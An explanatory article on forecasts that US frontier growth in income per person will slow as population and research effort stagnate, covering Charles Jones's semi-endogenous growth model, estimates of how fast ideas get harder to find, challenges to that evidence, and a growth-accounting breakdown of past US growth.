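# Forecasts that economic growth at the technological frontier will slow as population and research inputs stagnate

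## What does a forecast of slower frontier growth claim?

Frontier growth is the growth of output per person in the economies that use the best technology available at the time. Some economists expect it to slow over the coming decades, mainly because new technology comes from people who look for it, and the number of those people cannot keep rising at its twentieth-century pace if birth rates stay low and the shares of people who go to university and into research stop rising. The theory behind this expectation is called semi-endogenous growth, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones is one of its originators. Most official bodies that need a growth rate for the next 30 or 75 years, for instance to project pension costs, simply assume a rate close to the historical average. Other writers expect AI to do the work of researchers, in which case a shortage of human researchers might no longer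 matter.

Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, defines the frontier as the richest set of countries in any given period and, like most of the literature, uses the United States to represent it. This is partly for convenience, since US income figures are continuous from 1870. A better reason to look only at rich countries is that a poor country can grow very fast for decades by adopting machines and methods already developed elsewhere, so its growth rate is a poor measure of how quickly new technology arrives. A country at the frontier has already adopted most of what is available. Americans also benefit from research in Germany, Japan and China, so the US growth rate measures the result of research worldwide, not just American research.

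US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. In 2009 dollars it rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014.

### Four growth rates that are easy to confuse

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, here always adjusted for inflation. It grows when there are more people and when each person produces more, and for small rates the two growth rates roughly add. *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth* (Fernald 2016), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the traditional rule of thumb that 2 percent growth in output per person plus ¾ percent growth in population makes 2¾ percent growth in GDP. If population growth drops to 0.1 percent a year, as the Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects for the United States after the next decade, and output per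 person grows as before, GDP growth falls to 2.1 percent. After 50 years the economy is 2.8 times its starting size instead of 3.9 times. That difference matters a good deal to a government with debts to service, but the average person is 2.7 times as rich as at the start in both cases.

So the population figures alone imply a slowdown in total GDP, without a theory of ideas. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), on the US public pension and disability programme, projects that GDP growth will fall from 2.8 percent a year in 1969–2019 to 1.7 percent after 2035, although output per hour grows at practically the same rate in both periods. Other projections combine the two kinds of slowdown. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026), GDP growth halves from 2.2 to 1.1 percent.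 Population growth falls from 0.47 to 0.08 percent, which accounts for a little over a third of the drop, and slower growth per person accounts for the rest.

The disputed claim is that output per person will also slow. Output per person equals output per hour worked (labour productivity) times hours worked per person, so it can slow if growth in either one slows. In the second half of the twentieth century, US output per person rose faster than output per hour because the baby-boom generation was reaching working age and more women were taking paid jobs. Fernald expects the reverse as the baby boomers retire, with output per hour growing about 1.1 percent a year and output per person only 0.9 percent.

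Labour productivity has parts of its own. An hour of work yields more when the worker has more equipment, when the worker is better educated or more experienced, and when the same people with the same equipment find a better way to do the job. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, growth in labour productivity is approximately the sum of three terms:

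- growth in TFP;
- growth in capital per hour, weighted by capital's share of costs;
- growth in the skill and experience of the workforce, weighted by labour's share.

TFP is a remainder, and it picks up better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms as well as new technology. It is nonetheless the closest thing in the national accounts to a measure of ideas at work, and it is large. In US private business between 1948 and 2013, Jones attributes 2.0 points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour to TFP. (His version of TFP also takes credit for the extra machines that firms install because technology has improved. If capital earns a third of income, that makes his rate about half as large again as the conventional one, so 1.3 percent in one study and 0.9 percent in another can describe the same economy.)

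Two forecasters can therefore both predict slower growth per person but make different claims. Fernald attributes the slowdown to retirements and to schooling that no longer rises as it did. He assumes that productivity, apart from education, will grow at its modest 1973–95 pace. Jones goes further and argues that the growth of ideas itself slows.

### What a percentage point is worth

Small differences between these growth rates compound into large differences in output per person over time. The table shows output per person as a multiple of its starting level.

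| Growth per year | After 50 years | After 100 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.7 | 7.2 | 35 years |
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 2.7 | 70 years |
| 0.3 percent | 1.2 | 1.3 | 231 years |

Slower growth still means rising incomes. A country that starts with an income of $50,000 per person reaches about $362,000 after a century of growth at 2 percent a year, $135,000 at 1 percent and $67,000 at 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, though, few people would notice an improvement over a working life.

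The paths are hard to tell apart over short periods. Ten years at 1 percent leave a country only about 9 percent poorer than ten years at 2 percent, and a deep recession alone can open a gap that large. The historical 2 percent is also an average over uneven periods. Jones reports 2.5 percent for 1950–1973 and 1.7 percent for 2001–2007. A poor decade therefore fits the old pattern and doesn't confirm the slowdown forecasts, which are about average growth over several decades.

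### Why the number of people looking for ideas might matter

Most things that make workers productive serve one user at a time. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, and if the workforce doubles while the stock of computers stays the same, there are half as many computers per worker. But as Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, once somebody has written the code for a spreadsheet program, a million people can use it simultaneously without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call the computer rival and the program nonrival. The design of a vaccine and calculus are also nonrival. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on nonrivalry in 1990 and received the Nobel Prize in economics for it in 2018.

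A person's income depends on the number of machines per person, but on the total stock of ideas, because everyone can use the same ideas at once. Population growth can therefore raise incomes, even though it leaves less land and equipment for each person. Some of the additional people will discover things, and each discovery can raise everyone else's income.

A steady growth rate requires a growing number of researchers. Suppose a fixed group of researchers finds ten useful ideas of equal size each year. Those ten ideas add 10 percent to the stock when the world knows a hundred ideas, but only 1 percent when it knows a thousand. In the long run, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, because the share of people doing research has to level off below 100 percent. Jones (2023) uses this reasoning in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, a paper for the central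 bankers' symposium at Jackson Hole, to get from the special nature of ideas to the conclusion that long-run growth in living standards depends on population growth.

The example assumes that researchers who know a thousand ideas find new ones no faster than researchers who know a hundred. If knowing ten times as many ideas made them ten times as productive, the same group would find a hundred ideas a year and growth would stay at 10 percent for ever. This is the rival theory, fully endogenous growth, and only evidence can decide between the two. The argument also assumes that the researchers are human.

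### Forecasts, projections and assumptions

People use words like "forecast" loosely, which causes much of the apparent disagreement about future growth. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, so anyone with the data can check whether it was right. For example, looking seven to ten years ahead from 2016, Fernald forecast GDP growth of 1.6 percent a year and growth per person of 0.9 percent.

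A conditional projection says what would follow if certain conditions held. Jones's best-known number is one. In the 2021 paper, he calculates that long-run growth of income per person would be 0.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent if the labour force grew by 1 percent a year and the other historical sources of growth, such as rising education, no longer contributed. He adds the caveat "unless something dramatic changes" and then spends a section on what might change: more researchers in China and India, more women among inventors, and machines that do research. He gives no date for the 0.3 percent. If growth were still 2 percent in 2060 because AI was doing the research, a forecast of slower growth would have been wrong, but the conditional projection would remain untested because its conditions had not been met.

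An assumption is a number used as an input to a calculation about something else. The US Social Security actuaries need a rate of productivity growth to calculate whether the pension fund can pay its benefits. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) sets it at 1.63 percent a year, based mainly on long historical averages. The trustees also call their central set of assumptions their best estimate, which blurs the line between an assumption and a forecast. Because a 75-year budget depends on the figure, it is hard to treat it as a mere placeholder, though it would be unfair to read it as a considered theory of technology. Agencies sometimes draw the distinction by time horizon instead. An older paper from the Congressional Budget Office uses "forecast" for the first two years of its outlook, when output may differ from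 its potential, and "projection" for the eight years after that.

### Three families of numbers

The slowdown projections are based on which sources of past growth can continue. Jones's projection of 0.3 percent is the starkest example. Fernald's nearer-term forecast takes a similar approach, though his reasons only partly overlap with Jones's.

The official baselines start from the historical average. The Social Security actuaries discuss the economist Robert Gordon's view that innovation has slowed since the 1970s, and the opposite view that AI will bring a revival. They find no consensus on how large the effect of AI will be or how long it will last, so they stay with the historical trend. This is defensible, since projecting 2 percent growth would have worked very well at almost any date since 1870, but it may not be cautious. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a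 decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, raises the possibility that all the inventions from electric light to the internet were needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, projecting the same rate forward assumes that equally important inventions will follow.

The third family consists of scenarios in which AI does research. One calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) begins with an economy where the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and TFP by 1.25 percent. AI research effort then catches up with human effort and keeps multiplying, and within a decade TFP rises about fiftyfold, as much as in more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The calculation uses the same kind of equation as Jones's slowdown, including the premise that ideas get harder to find. The results differ so much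 because effective research (the total effort of people and machines) grows by only 1 percent a year in Jones's case and far faster in the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also allows for a limit, since past some point extra researchers may have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments that must run one after another.

These families of forecasts measure growth in different things. Jones's 0.3 percent refers to income per person, the actuaries' 1.63 percent to output per hour, and the fiftyfold rise to TFP, so comparing the raw numbers would mislead. The forecasters also do not divide neatly into camps. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects "weak links", the tasks that machines cannot yet do, to delay the large gains until AI has taken over the great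 majority of them.

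## Why would income growth depend on growth in the number of researchers?

If a fixed group of researchers finds ten ideas a year, the stock of ideas grows by a smaller percentage each year. Jones uses this arithmetic to derive a formula for long-run growth in a 2022 article for the *Annual Review of Economics*, the published version of his 2021 paper. His basic model includes only people and ideas, leaving out machines, schooling and trade.

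### The model

Everyone in the model either makes goods or does research.

| Equation | In words |
|---|---|
| Y = A^σ × (L − R) | Output Y depends on the stock of ideas A and on the number of people who make goods, which is the population L minus the researchers R. |
| Growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β) | Researchers add to the stock of ideas. |
| R = s × L | A fixed share s of the population does research. |
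| L grows at rate n | The population grows by a constant percentage each year, for reasons outside the model. |

The first equation reflects the fact that ideas are nonrival. A firm can double its output by building an identical second factory and hiring the same number of workers for it, without having to invent the product again. New ideas raise output further, and the exponent σ (sigma) measures by how much. If σ is 1, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas raises output by 1 percent.

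Dividing output by population gives income per person, A^σ × (1 − s), which contains the whole stock of ideas, not ideas per person.

The second equation describes research. Its exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work, as when two laboratories race to make the same discovery. Doubling progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is ½.

The exponent β (beta) is the one that economists argue about. It measures how fast percentage improvements in productivity get harder to find as productivity rises:

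- If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers adds the same percentage to the stock every year, for ever.
- If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, but not by enough to keep the percentage constant.
- If β is 1, researchers add the same absolute amount each year, like the group that finds ten ideas a year however many it already knows.
- If β is above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks, because earlier researchers have taken the easy discoveries.

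Today's researchers may well be more productive than their predecessors because they have better tools and more knowledge to build on. People often raise this as an objection to the theory, but any β below 1 allows for it. A constant number of researchers could keep growth going only if β were zero or less.

### Deriving the growth rate

Growth is steady only if R^λ × A^(−β) stays constant. The number of researchers grows at the rate n, because researchers are a fixed share of the population, so R^λ grows at the rate λn. If the stock of ideas grows at some rate g, then A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg. The two movements cancel out when λn = βg, which gives

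g = λn / β

Income per person grows σ times as fast as the stock of ideas, so

growth of income per person = λσn / β = γn, where γ = λσ / β

Gamma (γ) is the degree of increasing returns. It is larger when ideas matter more for production (a higher σ), when researchers duplicate less of each other's work (a higher λ) and when ideas are easier to find (a lower β). When σ and λ are 1 and β is 3, γ is one third, which is the value Jones uses in projecting growth of 0.3 percent a year.

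An economy that starts at some other growth rate moves towards this one. Suppose that β is 3, the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and the stock of ideas starts out growing at the same rate. In the first year, new ideas become about 3 percent harder to find, but the number of people looking for them rises by only 1 percent. The growth rate therefore falls by about 2 percent, from 1 percent to 0.98 percent, and it keeps falling towards a third of a percent. An economy that starts below a third of a percent speeds up instead, because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

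The share of people who do research, s, does not appear in the formula. If a government doubled that share and γ were one third, income per person would eventually be about 26 percent higher than otherwise, less the small loss of output from people who stopped making goods. Growth would be faster during the transition and then return to γn. Level effects like this one can raise growth for decades, and Jones attributes most US growth since 1950 to them.

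### Where the theory came from

The theory began as a correction to models with a β of 0. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant growth rate, and doubling their number would double it. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reached a similar result in 1992 with a "quality ladder" model, in which each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage and a fixed number of researchers produces innovations at a constant rate. In both models, a permanent research subsidy raises the growth rate permanently, which gave economists a reason to care about the details of innovation policy.

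Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously while US growth had not. If β were 0, growth should have risen in proportion to the number of researchers, so he proposed a positive β. Samuel Kortum's 1997 model addressed a related puzzle, the falling number of patents per researcher. In 1998 Paul Segerstrom kept the quality ladder but made each improvement harder to achieve than the one before. In all of these models, steady growth requires growing research effort. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

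Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model of learning by doing linked income growth to population growth before this debate began. Some standard models of international trade also link the two when economists add a growing population to them. According to Jones, almost any model with increasing returns has this link.

### Testing whether ideas get harder to find

Growth researchers still usually assumed that β was 0. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). They divided the growth rate of productivity by the amount of research effort and called the result research productivity. If β is 0, research productivity should stay constant, so doubling the effort should double the growth rate.

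For the whole US economy, they measured research output by TFP growth in each decade. They based research input on investment in "intellectual property products" from the national accounts, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They divided this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired.

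By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year. TFP growth was somewhat lower at the end of the period than at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, almost entirely because of the rise in research effort. It recovered slightly in the 1990s, when computers briefly raised TFP growth, but still fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s.

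The best-known case in the study is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year for nearly half a century, but to keep up this pace the industry eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for the treatment of cancer and heart disease.

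When growth is steady and λ is 1, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of productivity. For chips, that is 6.8 percent divided by 35 percent, or about 0.2. The next table gives this and two other estimates that Jones reports. The last column shows how much research effort must increase each time productivity doubles to keep productivity growing at the same percentage rate.

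| Field | β | Research needed after productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | about 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| Whole US economy | about 3 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 or 7 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Chips have the lowest β despite the 18-fold increase in research effort because chip density doubled about 21 times over the period. Each doubling required only 15 percent more effort than the last, which compounds to a factor of 18, so chips were a very good field to do research in. If the whole economy had a β of 0.2, population growth of 1 percent a year would be enough for income to grow 5 percent a year.

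The β of 3 for the whole economy assumes that researchers do not duplicate each other's work. If λ were ½, the same data would imply a β of 1.5, so the ratio of λ to β, which enters γ, would not change. How economists count research effort matters more. Jones suspects that they undercount it, since the work of starting a new firm rarely appears in research statistics and most measured research takes place in manufacturing. Undercounting by a constant proportion would not affect the estimate, because only the growth rate of research effort enters the calculation. If uncounted research grew more slowly than the official figures, the true β would be lower and the long-run growth rate higher.

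The forecast of a slowdown depends on two premises: β is above 0, and research effort has no permanent source of growth apart from a growing number of people. The forecast would fail if either premise were false. If β were 1 instead of 3, the slowdown would only be milder, with long-run growth equal to population growth instead of a third of it. If population growth falls to zero, long-run income growth does too, whatever the size of γ, because it equals γ times population growth.

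### Could new products keep growth going?

Around 1998 several economists, among them Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and Peter Howitt, found a way to keep β at 0 despite the enormous rise in research. They argued that a larger economy makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers over them. Suppose 100 researchers work on ten products, ten on each. If the population doubles, 200 researchers work on twenty products, still ten on each, so each product improves as fast as before. Total research has doubled but growth has not changed, which fits the US data, where research rose and growth stayed steady.

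If they were right, the forecast would be wrong. When the population stopped growing, each product would still have ten researchers and would keep improving at the same rate. Growth would then depend on the share of people who do research, which can stay constant in a constant population.

The case studies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* mainly test this argument. Computer chips and corn are each a single product line. If the argument were right, the number of researchers needed to keep chips improving at the same rate should not have risen between 1971 and 2014, but it rose 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be unusual, so they add data on firms listed on the stock market. These data are of lower quality, but research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms, by an average of about 10 percent a year.

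Every product line might run into diminishing returns while people keep inventing new ones, such as steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing. Case studies of single products would miss the growth that comes from new product lines. The figures for the whole economy include that growth, and they still show the 41-fold decline. Anyone defending a β of 0 therefore has to explain away both sets of evidence. That may be possible, and Jones himself claims only that the case studies raise questions about the product-line models, but the evidence so far is against those models.

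### Could better researchers replace additional ones?

Research effort depends on how good researchers are as well as on how many there are. If their skills could grow by a constant percentage every year, research effort would keep growing even with a constant population. Robert Lucas published a model in 1988 in which skills grow in this way, and Jones examines what it would take for the model to be right. He writes the growth of a person's skill h as

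change in h = u × h^ψ − δ × h

Here u is the fraction of time the person spends learning, δ (delta) is the rate at which skills fade, and ψ (psi) measures how much existing skill helps with learning more. If ψ is below 1, skills level off. More schooling raises the level they reach but cannot keep them growing. A constant amount of schooling can keep skills growing indefinitely only if ψ is exactly 1, as Lucas assumed.

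Jones sees essentially no evidence for this. It would mean that a child whose parents have twice as much education and skill learns twice as much in every hour at school. Countries that invest more in education would also grow permanently faster than others. The United States, with its high level of schooling, should then have outgrown the rest in the twentieth century, and its growth should have accelerated as schooling rose, but neither happened. Labour economists usually find that an extra year of school raises earnings by a fixed percentage. At 5 percent a year, raising everyone's schooling from 10 to 15 years would produce a one-time productivity gain of about 28 percent.

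Jones's own theory also requires something that grows in proportion to itself, in this case the population. He argues that this assumption is natural for people but not for skills or ideas, because people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. That is a fair defence of the equation's form, but it does not guarantee that the population growth rate, n, is positive. Given present birth rates, the assumption that n is positive is the weaker one.

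The average ability of researchers may have fallen. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, note that the share of the US labour force in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people became researchers first, those who joined later would lower the average. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who leave research for other graduate jobs earn less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its typical members. Using a model fitted to such data, they estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Most of the decline comes from the expansion of college education, which made the average graduate less exceptional.

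Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In an appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare two groups of Americans who took the same aptitude test about two decades apart. Those who became scientists or engineers scored lower in the later group than in the earlier one, but other workers did not. They also find that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s received over 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that the later inventors might lack experience rather than ability, for example because there is now more to learn before anyone can contribute.

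A 49 percent decline in researcher quality over 57 years lowers the growth of effective research by about 1.2 percentage points a year. Much of the apparent fall in research productivity would then reflect lower researcher quality. According to the abstract of a later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, which extends the data to 2021, the decline in research productivity after adjusting for ability is half as large as earlier studies found.

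The dilution of talent ends when the research share stops rising, whereas a positive β makes research harder for as long as the stock of ideas grows. If past growth came from smaller increases in effective research, γ must be larger than Jones supposed. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that long-run growth would be 1.85 times as high as in the standard estimates, which in Jones's original model adds half a percentage point a year. The multiple is uncertain because it depends on how well earnings measure research ability. But growth would still slow, because long-run growth in their model is proportional to population growth, as it is in a model without differences in ability.

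### Is it ideas that have become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues measured the output of research by productivity growth rather than by counting ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that this combines two steps, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Slow growth could come from a problem at either step, or from something unrelated to research, such as regulation or weak competition.

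To separate the steps, they matched US patents to census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021. Overall, their data show the familiar pattern of research spending tripling with no lasting increase in growth. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half. They fell only among firms listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on. Additional spending by a given firm also became more effective. A 10 percent increase in research spending went with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6 percent more in the 2010s.

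The second step also held up. In the first years of the data, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster, and by 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. But the part of firms' growth that their own patents do not explain declined from the early 1990s onwards. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because very large companies keep competitors from using them.

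This is the most serious recent challenge to the theory because it offers a different reason why so much additional research has brought so little additional growth. A growing stock of ideas would be a permanent cause, but governments could address market power, and a constant research effort might then sustain more growth than Jones expects.

However, the patent figures do not show that β is 0. In Romer's model, the number of ideas per researcher rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, so a 50% increase in patents per dollar would fit the model only if the stock had grown by no more than 50%. With a β between 0 and 1, patents per dollar would still rise, but more slowly than the stock. So if patents are a good count of ideas, the findings are evidence against a β of 3 but are consistent with semi-endogenous growth with a smaller β. Fort and colleagues point out that patents cover only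 some ideas, and that the others might matter more and be getting scarcer. They also note that their results concern the number of new patents, and that more patents each year need not mean the stock is growing at a faster rate.

If ideas were as easy to find as in Romer's model, the threefold rise in research should have tripled growth, and other forces must have cancelled almost exactly that much. Such a coincidence is possible over four decades, but the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured has been rising without a matching rise in growth since the 1930s. A positive β explains the whole period with one assumption.

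*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests how research could become more rewarding for firms without raising growth. In data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, the effect of research on a firm's own productivity rose sharply, but new ideas also seem to have made rivals' technology obsolete sooner. If one company's new engine replaces another's after three years instead of ten, both companies are inventing successfully, but part of each invention's value only replaces value lost from an earlier one. This affects a forecast of total growth in much the same way as ideas becoming harder to find, because the same net improvement takes more research.

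A shortage of equipment may also limit research. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) add laboratory equipment and other research capital to the calculation and measure ideas by patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They estimate that equipment and researchers complement each other, so a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute. On their account, researchers' productivity rose by about 1 percent a year, and research capital has been the scarce input.

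More equipment would raise the output of ideas, but long-run growth might still depend on population growth. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, model an economy in which research uses both people and money. A richer economy spends more on research, which makes it richer still, and this feedback increases the effect of population growth on income growth. Unless the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, long-run growth still depends on population growth, and a higher rate of saving or research spending changes only the level of income. They also find that innovation can alternate between good and bad periods, rather than settle into steady growth, if knowledge becomes obsolete and a larger stock of it makes discovery much harder. They chose the numbers for that result to explore the theory, not to describe an actual economy.

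### Whose population counts?

The formula γn describes a closed economy that uses only its own ideas, and no country is like that. Jones stresses that ideas eventually spread to essentially all countries, so the growth rates of Kenya, Japan and France do not depend mainly on their own population growth. Applied to individual countries, the formula would wrongly predict that those with faster population growth get rich faster. Kenya's population has grown much faster than Japan's for decades without Kenya catching up.

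R is therefore the research effort of all the countries that add to the common stock of ideas, and n is the growth rate of their combined population. If the American population stopped growing while the number of researchers elsewhere kept rising, Americans could still get richer by using ideas from abroad. A baby boom in a small country would barely raise its long-run income per person, because its additional researchers would contribute only a tiny fraction of the world's ideas.

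Including foreign research also affects the estimate of β. In their estimate for the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues counted only American research spending. If research grew faster in the rest of the world than in the United States, the same US growth required an even larger increase in effort, and β would be higher than 3. They considered this kind of adjustment and concluded that it would not change the basic result. Forecasters have a harder problem in deciding which countries to include and from what date, because a country that has only recently begun advanced research can increase the world's research effort for decades even if its own population is shrinking.

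## How much of past growth came from sources that run out?

US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and the labour force by about 1 percent. With a γ of one third, population growth explains only 0.33 of those 2 percentage points, or about a sixth. Jones nonetheless holds that population growth is the only lasting source of rising incomes. Both claims can be true if the other five sixths came from one-time changes, such as longer schooling, that went on for decades. Growth would then slow when those changes ended, even if the population kept growing at the same rate.

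### Where the 2 percent came from

To divide up past growth, Jones adds machines, schooling and employment to his model of people and ideas. Income per person becomes a product of six factors:

income per person = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × ℓ × (1 − s) × M × A

K/Y is the stock of machines and buildings relative to yearly output, and α is capital's share of income. h is the average worker's skill, ℓ is the share of the population in work, and 1 − s is the share of workers who make goods instead of doing research. M measures how well the economy matches people and capital to jobs. It equals 1 when moving them around could not raise output, and is lower when talent or equipment is wasted. A is the stock of ideas, as before. When factors multiply, their growth rates add, so the 2 percent splits into separate contributions.

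| Source | Points per year | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 | measured |
| Human capital (schooling) | 0.5 | measured years of school, times an estimated return |
| Share of people in work | 0.2 | measured |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | rough figure from one study |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | what remains after assuming γ |
| Population | 0.3 | assumed γ of 1/3, times 1 percent |

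Americans gained slightly less than a year of schooling per decade over the twentieth century. A year of school raises earnings by 5 to 7 percent, so workers became about 5 percent more productive each decade, or 0.5 percent a year. The share of people in work rose from around 55 to 62 percent after 1950 as women took paid jobs, which added another 0.2 points a year. The share of workers outside research hardly changed, because so few people work in research. That leaves 1.3 points of the 2 percent annual growth in output per person for total factor productivity (TFP).

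Part of TFP growth came from using people's abilities better. Discrimination used to keep many talented women and Black Americans out of the jobs they would have done best. In a 2019 study, Jones and three other economists estimate that the decline in discrimination raised growth in output per worker by 0.3 points a year between 1960 and 2010. Jones "pencils in" this figure and admits it is very uncertain. Other researchers find that the allocation of resources in US manufacturing got worse over time, although at least two thirds of that change may be measurement error. After subtracting the 0.3 points, Jones attributes the remaining 1.0 point to ideas.

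Jones counts capital's contribution as zero, even though Americans work with far more equipment than they did in 1950, because capital has grown only about as fast as output. He credits the additional machines to the ideas and skills that made them worth buying. Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Jon Samuels use the older convention, which counts each additional machine as a separate source of growth. In a chapter of Lindsey's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* (2015), they attribute more than half of US GDP growth between 1947 and 2012 to capital and only 20 percent to innovation. Their method doesn't produce a more optimistic forecast, because in their long-run projections capital cannot grow faster than output.

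### How much depends on the assumed γ?

The figures for research intensity and population both depend on an assumed value of γ and are not separate measurements. In the model, the contribution of ideas equals γ times the growth of research effort, which grows with the labour force and the share of workers who do research. The 1.0 point contributed by ideas cannot determine both γ and the growth of the research share, so Jones sets γ to one third. Research effort must then have grown by 3 percent a year, with 1 percent coming from the labour force and 2 percent from rising research intensity.

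If γ were one half, research effort would have grown by only 2 percent a year, and population and research intensity would have contributed 0.5 percentage points each. If γ were 1, population growth would account for all of the contribution from ideas.

Some estimates of γ are that high. Jones cites an estimate of 0.89, based on the settlement of Germans from the east in West Germany after the Second World War, and a range of 0.7 to 1.3, based on European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920. Both compare regions that received more migrants with those that received fewer. Jones suspects that they count activity that merely moved between regions, which would add nothing to the national total. Also, with a γ of 0.89, the research share could have grown by only about 0.1 percent a year, but nearly every count of researchers shows a large rise.

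*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) attributes 0.4 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in output per hour between 1950 and 2007 to human capital and the remaining 1.6 to ideas, with nothing for better allocation. Over the same period, the number of researchers in the advanced economies grew by 4.2 percent a year. Dividing 1.6 by 4.2 gives a γ of 0.38, meaning that each 1 percent increase in researchers went with a 0.38 percent increase in output per hour from ideas. By this estimate, rising research intensity contributed 1.2 of the 1.6 points and population growth 0.4.

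The estimate of γ depends on how much productivity growth came from ideas. If ideas contributed only 1.0 percentage point, as in Jones's later accounting, and research still grew by 4.2 percent a year, γ would be 0.24. The possible values therefore run from 0.24 to 0.38, which implies long-run growth of 0.24 to 0.38 percent if the labour force grows by 1 percent a year. The differences within this range matter little to a forecast of a slowdown from 2 percent. Only a much larger γ would change the forecast substantially, and that would require effective research to have grown much more slowly than the number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu find that the average ability of researchers has fallen, which suggests a larger γ, but only enough to about double the long-run rate.

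The method goes back to *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002), which grew out of an earlier paper called "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth". The estimated shares changed between versions. A draft from 2000 attributes 30 percent of US growth between 1950 and 1993 to education, 50 percent to worldwide research intensity and 10 to 15 percent to population. Another draft covers 1965 to 1990 and attributes about 25 percent to population. In the published version, education and research intensity together explain 80 percent and population less than 20. The period and the method of measurement evidently affect the result, but in every version most of the growth comes from something other than population.

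### Why the other sources cannot last

Every factor in the formula except the stock of ideas eventually stops rising. The share of people with jobs cannot exceed 100 percent, the allocation of talent can improve only until no talent is misallocated, and people cannot spend more than their whole lives in school. The ratio of capital to output settles at a constant level when growth is steady. The share of workers doing research also has an upper limit, so the growth of ideas eventually depends on growth in the labour force.

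These are level effects. The rise in employment from 55 to 62 percent of the population made the average American about 13 percent richer, and that gain is permanent. To get another 13 percent from the same source, employment would have to rise to about 70 percent.

The temporary sources of growth must eventually run out, but their limits give almost no indication of when. The share of the whole population, including children, with jobs could rise by 0.2 percentage points a year for about 240 years before reaching 100 percent. If one worker in a hundred did research today, the research share could grow by 2 percent a year for about 230 years before every worker was a researcher. A forecast that growth will slow this century therefore needs evidence that these sources are already running out.

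There is good evidence that schooling in the United States has stopped rising. Americans born in the 1880s spent around 7 years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but schooling seems to have leveled off at slightly less than 14 years for more recent cohorts. About 85 percent of young people finish high school and a third graduate from four-year colleges, and Jones reports that both shares have been flat since the 1990s. Fernald and Jones point out that, in theory, schooling could have kept rising along with life expectancy, or even faster for a long time.

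The average worker's schooling keeps rising for some decades after young people's schooling has levelled off, because retiring workers have less education than those who replace them. Jorgenson, Ho and Samuels account for this delay in their projection in Lindsey's volume by assuming that future young adults will be as likely to hold a degree as those of 2012, while older people keep the education they already have. On these assumptions, growth in labour quality, which comes mainly from education, falls from 0.46 percent a year in 1990–2012 to 0.09 percent in 2012–2022.

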